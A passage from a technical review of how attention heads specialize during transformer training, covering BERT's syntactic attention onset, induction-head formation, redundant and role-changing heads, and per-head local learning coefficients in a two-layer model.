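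The jump happened at nearly the same point in all three runs, but the stability of the attachment score afterward differed between runs. Accuracy on a few of the BLiMP tests fell at the structure onset, which the average BLiMP score doesn't show.

Similar evidence comes from MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT-base runs with different random seeds. Five of these runs have intermediate checkpoints, but the attachment score had already jumped by step 20,000, the first checkpoint after the start. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) finds that the average weight in these five runs followed two different paths before converging, although the loss fell at about the same rate in all five.

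Across 25 finished MultiBERTs models, Chen and colleagues found no relationship between the attachment score and either the loss or BLiMP accuracy. They report $R^2$ values of −2,821 and −317, which cannot be squared correlations, because those are never negative. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether the jump matters, because if all 25 models had already gone through it, the remaining differences in their scores could be unimportant even if the jump was essential.

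Chen and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions BERT's summary vectors occupied, using one vector per text. The number fell before the structure onset, rose between the two onsets, and then fell again. Each summary vector combines the work of the whole network, so this measure cannot show whether any two heads were alike, and the first fall does not establish that the heads were converging on a common role.

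### Suppressing and promoting the structure

Earlier studies had shown that removing syntactic heads from a trained model does more damage than removing other heads. This doesn't establish that a model needs them in order to learn grammar, because a network can come to depend on something it could have learned without. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training, by changing the loss to

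$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\Big(\max_h\alpha^h_{ij}+\max_h\alpha^h_{ji}\Big).$$

The sum runs over grammatically linked pairs of words, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses attention between linked words, and a negative one promotes it.

The next table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and each model was trained further on these tasks before being tested.

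| Treatment of the structure | Prediction loss at 100,000 / 300,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 / 1.55 | 74% / 75% | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 / 1.76 | 67% / 62% | 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 / 2.17 | 74% / 77% | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 / 1.55 | 75% / 76% | 0.74 / 0.75 |

With suppression throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible. The suppressed model's loss began to drop at about 6,000 steps, so it was briefly lower than the ordinary model's. The suppressed model then improved more gradually and fell behind. Its loss of 2.02 corresponds to a typical probability of 13 percent for the correct token, compared with 17 percent for the ordinary model's loss of 1.77.

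Chen and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed model's BLiMP accuracy was 7 percentage points lower, a difference of about two standard errors that passes their significance test. But accuracy stayed above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the GLUE average had nearly caught up by 300,000 steps. They also say the model eventually develops other ways to represent some capabilities it would otherwise build on syntactic attention.

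Promoting the structure lowered the loss early on but raised it considerably later. BLiMP accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training or slightly higher. Because accuracy started to climb before the attachment score had finished rising, Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention may only have to reach a certain level. These models also show the risk of substituting a named role for the theory's teacher. Saad and Solla's student lowers its error by matching the teacher's units, but BERT's loss got worse when its heads had to match the linguists' dependencies more closely than usual.

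When suppression lasted for only the first 3,000 steps, the structure onset came earlier and the jump was larger. The loss at 100,000 steps was slightly but significantly lower than in ordinary training. This comparison is somewhat biased toward brief suppression, because Chen and colleagues used that same loss to choose 3,000 steps as the best of several durations. The advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

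Longer suppression made the jump later and smaller, and long enough suppression prevented it. Models whose suppression ended during the loss drop that begins at about 6,000 steps had higher loss and lower GLUE and BLiMP scores than models whose suppression ended earlier or later. The pattern was the same when Chen and colleagues trained every model for exactly 50,000 steps after suppression ended, so a shortage of ordinary training doesn't explain it.

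None of these experiments tests whether heads have to specialize. The penalty depends only on the strongest attention between two linked words, so it is the same whether one head or all 144 attend from *birds* to *eat* with weight 0.5. Suppression therefore removes attention to grammatical neighbors whether it comes from one specialized head or from many identical ones.

The penalty also affects attention to nearby words in general. In "Hungry birds eat small seeds", three of the four grammatically linked pairs are next to each other. Suppressing attention within these pairs makes it harder to use local context, which could by itself raise the loss and lower BLiMP accuracy. An equally strong penalty on attention between words that are just as close but not grammatically linked would help separate the two effects.

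Part of the result holds in models that read from left to right. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found an abrupt rise in the attachment score followed by a rise in BLiMP accuracy in the Pythia models and in small versions of GPT-2. They also applied the same kind of penalty to a two-layer GPT-2. With $\lambda=0.001$, the attachment score rose briefly and then declined almost to zero, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it hardly rose. BLiMP accuracy was lower with the weaker penalty than with none, and lowest with the stronger one.

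### Competition between two strategies

To explain why brief suppression can help, Chen and colleagues propose that syntactic attention competes with another way of predicting hidden words. This other strategy uses the general content of the surrounding text, largely ignoring word order. In a passage about cooking, for example, it would make *oven* a likely word even without any clue from the words beside the gap. Syntactic attention is a simple strategy that BERT normally relies on early in training, and it may hold back learning from wider context. When suppression blocks syntactic attention, the other strategy develops sooner.

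Their main evidence comes from short stretches of text with one hidden token. In the suppressed model, predictions from the longest stretches improved first, from about the time of the early loss drop, followed by those from shorter ones. In ordinary training, predictions from stretches of all lengths improved together at the structure onset. However, checkpoints were less frequent by then, so the improvements could also have come one after another between checkpoints.

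Attention in the suppressed model also depended less on the distance between words. This is weaker evidence, because penalizing attention between words that are usually close has that effect whether or not two strategies compete. The paper is inconsistent about whether suppression spread each head's attention more widely. Its text gives the suppressed model a higher entropy, but the graph's caption gives it a lower one.

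The effect of longer suppression on the attachment score fits the proposal that once BERT has adopted the alternative strategy, it no longer switches to syntactic attention. But competition alone doesn't explain why ending the suppression during the early loss drop was worse than ending it afterward. Chen and colleagues suggest that a change to the training objective does lasting harm if it comes during a transition.

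They describe the competition at the level of the whole network. If the two strategies compete for the same heads, the heads that take up long-range roles under suppression should often be ones that would otherwise have become syntactic. Researchers could test this by training two models from the same starting weights, one with suppression and one without, and comparing the roles of the same-numbered heads.

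### Were the heads alike before the jump?

The attachment score is closer to the theory's $R$ than to its $Q$. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) call such scores proxies for the overlap between heads and features. But a score that keeps only the best head for each relation leaves out how the other heads overlap with the same features, which is most of what $R$ contains. The paper also examines how the score changes with the amount of training data. The sudden rise appeared again during training in a BERT with four layers of eight heads, provided the training set was large enough.

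In the example sentence, three quite different histories would all take the attachment score from a low value to 100 percent:

| Heads before the jump | Heads after the jump | Similarity between heads |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | Some like head A, the rest like head B | Falls |
| All different, none of them syntactic | One like head A, one like head B, the rest unchanged | Stays low |
| All different, none of them syntactic | All copies of one head that links every word correctly | Rises |

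The last case is possible because one head can link all four words correctly, for instance with weights of 0.5 from *birds* and *seeds* to *eat* and 0.4 from each adjective to its noun. The theory predicts only the first history.

Permutation symmetry applies only to heads in the same layer, because a head moved from layer 3 to layer 8 would receive different inputs. If the best head for adjectives is in one layer and the best head for subjects is in another, training had no symmetry between them to break. Chen and colleagues don't report which heads they selected for the score at each checkpoint.

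These results partly support the predicted signature, since the drop in loss and the appearance of syntactic heads are both fast and happen together. The loss must have been falling more slowly beforehand, but Chen and colleagues don't measure how flat it was. They also don't measure how similar the heads were before the jump, or any split between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes heads as "indistinguishable and interchangeable" before or very early in training. Heads in a layer are interchangeable because of permutation symmetry, but they can still differ from one another.

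Two measurements on the same checkpoints would settle the question. One is every head's attachment score for every relation, which approximates the whole table of $R$. Within each layer, these scores should spread apart at the jump. The other is the similarity of attention patterns between all pairs of heads in a layer, which should fall as the loss drops. Plotting both for each run separately, using checkpoints every few hundred steps from step 0 to 40,000, would show the order of events.

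*What Does BERT Look At?* made the second measurement on a fully trained BERT by computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention distributions of every pair of heads. Heads in the same layer often had fairly similar patterns. Repeating the measurement on earlier checkpoints would show whether these heads were once even more alike or became similar during training.

Untrained heads all spread their attention almost evenly, so high similarity before the jump is informative only if heads stay similar after they start to attend selectively. Training can also increase similarity. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compared a six-layer BERT trained on Wikipedia with one trained on random data. Heads in different layers had more similar attention in the Wikipedia model, whether the test text was natural or random.

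The public MultiBERTs checkpoints start too late, but some suitable earlier ones already exist. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) describes training new models from the same five sets of starting weights to provide checkpoints for the first 19,000 steps. The new checkpoints closely matched the public ones where the two series met.

No published study seems to have compared BERT's heads with each other across the jump. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) finds that the 12 heads in one layer of a trained BERT-like model each focus on a different subset of tokens, and describes this as spontaneous symmetry breaking. The theory predicts this outcome, but heads that differed from the start could also have reached it.

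Other studies follow individual heads over time in different models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracks the effect of disabling each head in a two-layer transformer. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compares the weights of each head in Pythia-1.4B with a feature that its theory predicts. Among the three layers it examines, the heads' similarities to that feature spread apart fastest in the middle one. This shows that the heads are becoming more different, but the comparison can miss differences between heads that match the feature equally well.

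Aoyama and Wilcox come closest to making the first of the two measurements. They defined an attachment score for single heads and computed it at five checkpoints around the jump in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They used it to test whether disabling syntactic heads changes how well a model predicts human reading times, and found no reliable relationship. Comparing the spread of those scores across each layer's heads before and after the jump would be a first test of whether the heads had been alike.

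## Induction heads and redundant heads in language models

Induction heads are attention heads that use a phrase's earlier appearance in a text to predict what comes next when the phrase is repeated. In language models that process text from left to right, they form abruptly early in training, while the loss is falling unusually fast. This resembles the predicted signature, but the same kind of change occurs in a small transformer with only one active head in the layer where induction heads form, so it does not require similar heads to divide the work. A better explanation for the abruptness is that an induction head depends on several parts, none of which helps much without the others.

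### Completing a repeated pattern

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some other tokens, then A again. An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it and so adds information about A to the vector at B's position. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that contain A as the preceding token, so the head attends to B. Its value and output matrices then raise the probability of B. This mechanism works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training.

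To find induction heads, researchers give the model $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens again. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is a head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$, its prefix-matching score is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

For the sequence A B C D A B C D, the score averages the attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and so on. With $n=50$, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far scores 0.014, and a perfect induction head scores 1. The score measures only where the head attends, so a full test also checks that the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to.

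The in-context learning score measures how much the whole model benefits from earlier text. It is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed both scores in 34 transformers, from one-layer models without feed-forward layers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the size of the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. (For the small models, the paper also gives a window of 1 to 3 billion tokens.)

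The loss curve has a bump in this window, where the loss falls more steeply than before or after. Elsewhere its decline only slows. The loss was still falling before the bump, so that earlier period is at best a weak version of the theory's plateau.

Predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

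One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. This also helps to rule out the learning rate schedule as the cause of the bump. In the small models, the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window, but the one-layer models had the same schedule.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture to make induction easier. They replaced each key $k_j$ with

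$$\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns for itself. The key at B can then contain information about A without a previous-token head. With this "smeared" key, one-layer models acquired in-context learning abruptly, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

Disabling heads gave the strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to the score. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from these heads. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for the large models. They also had only about 15 checkpoints per model, with the step number doubling each time. Most of these models had consecutive checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, only one of which lies inside the window. With checkpoints this far apart, it is less surprising that the changes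 appear simultaneous.

Olsson and colleagues alternatively suggest that the bump may occur because the models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which makes induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. Induction heads could then be one visible result of the change without accounting for most of it.

### Several induction heads in one model

Models often form more than one induction head. For example, the two-layer language model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has two induction heads and two previous-token heads.

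In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied induction heads using a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the images, whose label the model had to predict. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could predict reliably only by copying the right label from earlier in the sequence.

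The loss first reached a true plateau, at 50 percent accuracy. The model had learned to split its prediction between the two labels in the sequence but had not learned which label belonged to the repeated image. The loss then dropped to nearly zero and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent. During this drop, all eight heads in the second layer came to favor the correct label to some degree. Head 3 did so first and ended as the strongest.

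These heads were largely redundant. The trained network was still right about 98 percent of the time with head 3 as the only active head in the second layer, and also with head 3 disabled and the other seven active. Disabling any other single head had almost no effect, so removing heads one at a time would have made most of them look useless. The previous-token heads were also redundant, since three of them supplied input to the strongest induction heads in a many-to-many pattern, and head 3 could use any of the three.

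Singh and colleagues tested whether the weaker heads specialized in correcting head 3's mistakes, but the results were mixed. The other heads tended to do worse than usual on the sequences that head 3 got wrong when acting alone, which suggests that those sequences were harder. However, head 3 was relatively poor at copying two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 copied those two almost perfectly once they were made to attend to the right place.

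The extra heads sped up learning. Singh and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting weights with only one head active in the second layer. Each of the eight heads could learn the task by itself, but the loss dropped later than it did in the full network. Head 3 paired with any other head learned almost as fast as the full network.

### Three parts that depend on each other

To find the cause of the plateau, Singh and colleagues "clamped" parts of the circuit. Throughout training, they fixed those parts' activations at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the rest learn. In these runs, Head 3 was the only active head in the second layer.

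| Part supplied from the start | Part left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential decline |
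| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Exponential decline from the start |

Matching here means finding the position whose preceding token is the same as the current token, and copying means predicting the token found there. The model learns each of these parts smoothly when the others already work. The abrupt change appears when it has to learn at least two parts together.

A simplified version of Singh and colleagues' mathematical model shows why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be $\frac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

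$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc),$$

so $a$ barely grows while $b$ and $c$ are small. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, $a$ approaches 1 exponentially, without a plateau. If only $c$ is 1 and the other two start at 0.01, each grows in proportion to its own size and takes about $\ln100\approx4.6$ units of time to get close to 1. If all three start at 0.01, each grows in proportion to its square and takes about 100 units. The point where all three are zero is a saddle, as it is for the vectors in Singh and colleagues' version. A network can therefore have a plateau and a sudden drop even if no two of its parts ever do the same job.

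Using more kinds of images or more labels delayed the drop in the full network, and the clamped runs also showed which part caused each delay. With more kinds of images, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. With more labels, copying took much longer but matching did not.

### Predicting when induction heads emerge

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length largely determine the timing. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 50 to 350 million parameters, added the Pythia models with up to 7 billion, and recorded when the best head's prefix-matching score began to rise. For batches of $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the number of training steps was approximately

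$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With contexts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps for a batch size of 16 and 780 steps for a batch size of 512. The larger batch needs fewer steps but about nine times as many tokens. Model size had no significant effect, and timing varied little across three random seeds.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the number of tokens is $UBC$, and $BC$ alone varied from about 500 to 2 million. The formula also works less well for Olsson and colleagues' small models. For their batches of about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, it predicts induction heads after 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported window. Those contexts are longer than the ones the formula is based on, and the slowly rising learning rate may have caused part of the delay.

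Theory and experiment seem to conflict on how context length affects when induction heads emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified transformer, the time induction heads take to emerge grows with the square of the context length, and that only three dimensions of the weight space account for the emergence. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, induction heads emerged in fewer training steps when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study. Longer contexts make the right token harder to find, but in natural text they also provide more tokens per step and more repeated pairs to learn from.

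Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form at all without enough repetition in the training text. They generated texts in which they controlled two quantities: $f$, the share of tokens that complete a pattern A B … A, and $r$, how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed only when $r$ was above about $0.156\,f^{-0.378}$. B therefore has to follow about 37 percent of the time if 10 percent of tokens complete the pattern, and about 89 percent of the time if only 1 percent do.

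### Heads that change function

Some heads that begin as induction heads later take on another role. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, a prompt might list several words with their opposites and end with a word whose opposite the model must supply. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in the prompt, replaced the head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

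Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads' induction and function-vector scores across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

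This is a rare case of heads in a language model first sharing a useful role and then separating. But the function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training, whereas the theory predicts a rapid split, and Yin and Steinhardt do not link the change to a drop in loss. They also consider the possibility that the heads did not change roles completely but perform both functions, and that the induction score falls because the heads' attention becomes more varied. They think this is less likely, because function-vector heads without significant induction scores also matter a great deal.

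Induction heads and function-vector heads affect different measures of learning from context. In models above a billion parameters, when Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt fell no more than when they disabled random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than disabling function-vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues' results therefore concern the benefit of having more text to read, and may be only weak evidence of how well a large model learns a task from examples.

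### Removing heads from trained models

Before researchers discovered induction heads, they knew that some heads in trained transformers could be removed. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that many layers can be reduced to a single head without harming test performance, as long as the other layers keep theirs. Pruning heads across the whole network at once made performance collapse unless most heads remained. Apparently the other layers can compensate for one reduced layer, but not for many.

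Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) of an English–Russian translation model. Translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on the 100-point BLEU scale. Heads with recognizable roles, such as following grammatical relations, were pruned last. The model kept training while the method learned which heads to switch off, so the remaining heads could adapt.

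A head can be removable because it duplicates another or because it does very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most heads in Gemma-3-4B attend mainly to the first token or to the current position, so they bring in little information from the rest of the text, though this conclusion is based on inspecting attention patterns. *ProxyAttn* (2025) finds heads that are closer to duplicates. To save computation on long texts, it uses a few heads to estimate which parts of the text matter for the others. For this estimate, one head could stand in for all 32 in a Llama model, while a Qwen model needed about four.

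Attention heads can specialize even when some are removable, just as units in Goldt and colleagues' wide student networks can specialize even when some are duplicates. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that roughly one head per feature has to remain after pruning in a solvable attention model. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) derives both specialization and safe pruning from one theory, in which dividing the key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations they track.

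*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures redundancy during training, whereas pruning describes only the finished model. It uses linear regression to predict one head's key vectors from another's. In an untrained Llama-3.1 8B, the regression explained less than 5 percent of the variance on average, but in the trained model the heads predicted each other well. In the public checkpoints of OLMo-2, heads in the same layer used increasingly overlapping subspaces as training went on, and the overlap grew fastest for keys.

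Growing overlap is the opposite of a split, but the heads could have split earlier. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. If the OLMo-2 measurements start that late, they would miss a brief rise and fall in similarity before then. Growing overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that heads come to perform the same function. All heads in a layer receive the same vectors as input, and if training makes those vectors vary in fewer directions, the heads' keys become easier to predict from each other even if the heads perform different functions.

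### Interchangeable heads or interdependent parts

Both explanations of the abrupt change involve a saddle, so a plateau followed by a drop is consistent with either. However, they make different predictions about the heads.

| Observation | Prediction if similar heads split | Prediction if parts must fit together | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads before the drop | Share a useful role | Need not share one | Not measured |
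| Heads after the drop | Have different roles | One or several can be induction heads | Several share the role |
| Only one active head in the second layer | No split, so no abrupt drop | Abrupt drop remains | Abrupt drop remains |
| Previous-token step supplied | Little reason for a faster drop | Faster drop | Faster drop |

Singh and colleagues' single-head runs are the strongest evidence that the abrupt drop in loss doesn't require heads to separate, because a lone head has no other head in its layer to separate from. The drop remained abrupt even when they also supplied the previous-token step, which left no interchangeable heads to learn anything. Eight identical heads would act like one head with a larger output, so starting the full second layer from identical heads should not prevent the drop either.

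The one-layer control models had 12 interchangeable heads and no bump, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because heads cannot split into roles that the architecture doesn't allow. The smeared-key result is more informative. A one-layer model changed abruptly once smeared keys made induction possible for its heads, so an abrupt change does not require two layers. Such a head still has to combine a suitable key mixture with matching and copying, so the explanation is better stated in terms of interdependent parts than of layers.

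The wait varies little between seeds, which also fits an explanation based on interdependent parts somewhat better. In Saad and Solla's model, the wait depends strongly on small random differences between units, whereas the initial strength of a whole sub-circuit probably varies less from run to run.

This evidence comes mostly from a very small transformer on an artificial task. In a language model, heads could also diverge from each other during the same window, particularly if many mechanisms form at once. The prefix-matching score cannot detect this, because heads that all score near zero may still differ in ways unrelated to induction. Nobody seems to have compared the heads of a language model with each other across the bump, although the Pythia models have early enough checkpoints to do so, for instance with Bali and colleagues' similarity measure.

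Permutation symmetry explains why any head in a layer could become the main induction head. In Singh and colleagues' network, the starting weights seem to have determined which head did. Head 3 learned fastest when each head was trained alone, and it also emerged first when all eight were trained together.

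## Head differentiation in a two-layer transformer

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed every attention head of a language model while induction heads formed. They estimated how much the loss depends on each head's weights at checkpoints throughout training, but did not measure how similar the heads within a layer were. The estimates were similar across heads at first and then diverged, which is good evidence that the heads differentiated. It is weaker evidence that they began in a symmetric state, because heads that have learned nothing yet also get similar estimates.

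### The model and its five stages

The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. It has about 3.4 million weights, with about 33,000 in each head. The numbering starts at 0, so 0:5 is a head in the first layer and 1:5 is a head in the second.

The training run comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. That team trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text that includes computer code. They kept the learning rate constant, so changes in it can't explain any sudden development. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis. These intervals are short enough to time changes that most of the studies described so far could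 have missed.

They divided the run into five stages, placing a boundary wherever their estimate of the whole network's complexity briefly leveled off.

| Stage | Steps | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form |
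| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Training converges |

The loss curve does not clearly show these boundaries. The published version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), calls the link between complexity and development suggestive.

### The local learning coefficient

The complexity measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is low when the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss.

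Suppose the loss is $w^2$ for a single weight $w$. It stays below a small value $\epsilon$ as long as $w$ lies between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$, an interval whose length is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$, the length is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$. The LLC is this exponent, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$, 1/4 for $w^4$, and 0 for a weight that does not affect the loss. With many weights, the volume of the low-loss region replaces the length. If the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, their coefficients add.

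Nobody can calculate this volume for a transformer. The estimator introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) instead perturbs the weights and measures the average rise in loss:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big).$$

Here $w^*$ is the set of weights at the checkpoint, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. The average is over perturbed weights $w$, drawn with probability proportional to

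$$\exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The first term favors low loss, and the second keeps the perturbed weights near the checkpoint. The sampler draws these weights by combining gradient steps with random noise.

Without the second term, the estimator gives exactly 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. Wang and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, which changes these values considerably. The last column of the next table assumes perfect sampling.

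| Loss | Length of the interval where the loss is below 0.01 | True LLC | Estimate with $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| $100\,w^2$ | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| $w^4$ | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 0 | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

Hoogland and colleagues stress that the LLC does not measure curvature, and the true values for $w^2$ and $100\,w^2$ are indeed the same. But the estimates differ by a factor of four. For a quadratic loss with second derivative $h$, each direction contributes

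$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma/(n\beta)}=\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+6.7},$$

so the estimate mainly counts directions in which the loss curves steeply. A head's estimate can therefore rise simply because the loss has become more sensitive to its weights.

Wang and colleagues computed a separate value for each head by perturbing only that head's weights and holding the rest of the network fixed. They call this value a weight-refined LLC. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code. They also combined the two to estimate how much a given head matters for a given kind of text.

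### Diverging curves and head types

The weight-refined LLCs of the heads followed similar curves early in training, then gradually diverged. To check whether the differences were meaningful, Wang and colleagues classified the heads by what they did at the end of training. They replaced each head's output with its average, searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked which patterns would have helped predict those tokens.

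In the first layer, heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, while 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. In the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. The other eleven heads across both layers are multigram heads, which predict common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as "neither … nor".

Grouping the second layer's curves into two clusters separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Two heads picked at random from the eight would be the induction heads one time in 28. Four clustering methods largely agreed, but Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because standard criteria did not work well with only eight curves per layer.

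The match was looser in the first layer. With two clusters, the algorithm grouped the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. Its curve diverged from those of the other multigram heads in the early stages, possibly because it attended mainly to spaces at step 8,500.

Among the second-layer heads, those with higher final LLC values tended to memorize more multigrams. The induction heads and a head that matches brackets had lower values. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of complexity, since a short rule can describe what the induction and bracket-matching heads do, while memorized phrases have to be listed individually.

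At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary training text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value than 1:7 on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that 1:6 would be more specialized in the kinds of repetition common in code. Ablation supported this, as the tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters. Two heads can therefore have the same value on one data set while having somewhat different functions.

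Head 1:7 also became an induction head several thousand steps before 1:6, so the two heads did not learn induction together and then divide it between them. Their later difference on code could still have come from dividing a shared role, but the final examples don't show when that difference began.

### Heads that change roles

Comparing the heads at steps 8,500 and 50,000 shows that several changed function after the end of LM3. Heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:7 all began by predicting short token sequences. The first two became previous-token heads, while 0:7 began supporting bracket matching. At step 8,500, 0:7 was helping to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", but neither was among the tokens most affected by removing the head at step 50,000.

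Some tasks moved from one head to another. Head 0:0 first predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". Head 1:0 showed no sign of involvement in this task at step 8,500, but had taken it over by the end of training. Head 0:0 still predicted the same letters at the end of words such as "Santiago". Similarly, head 1:1 took over from head 0:7 in predicting "than" after "more".

Wang and colleagues think many of these changes are part of a larger reorganization. At first, the multigram heads in both layers memorize simple sequences independently. From around the end of LM3, the first-layer multigram heads lose some of these sequences and start to supply information to the second layer, which learns more complicated ones.

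They tested this on nested brackets. The second-layer head 1:5 predicts closing brackets, and ablating it raised the loss sharply. They then ablated the first-layer multigram heads only as input to 1:5. This second ablation raised the loss on nested brackets from about the time of the proposed reorganization onward. By the end of training, it had little effect on non-nested brackets.

The bracket result is good evidence of specialization, because the interaction between the heads reduces the loss on a particular task. But this division of work is between layers, where permutation symmetry does not apply.

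### Curvature, ablation and other training runs

Wang and colleagues compared their results with the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions. For the whole network, the trace also showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. After LM4 it kept rising, while the LLC mostly leveled off. For single heads, the trace distinguished the current-token head and, partly, the previous-token heads, but the trace for head 1:6 looked much like that of a multigram head. On code, the results were too noisy to interpret.

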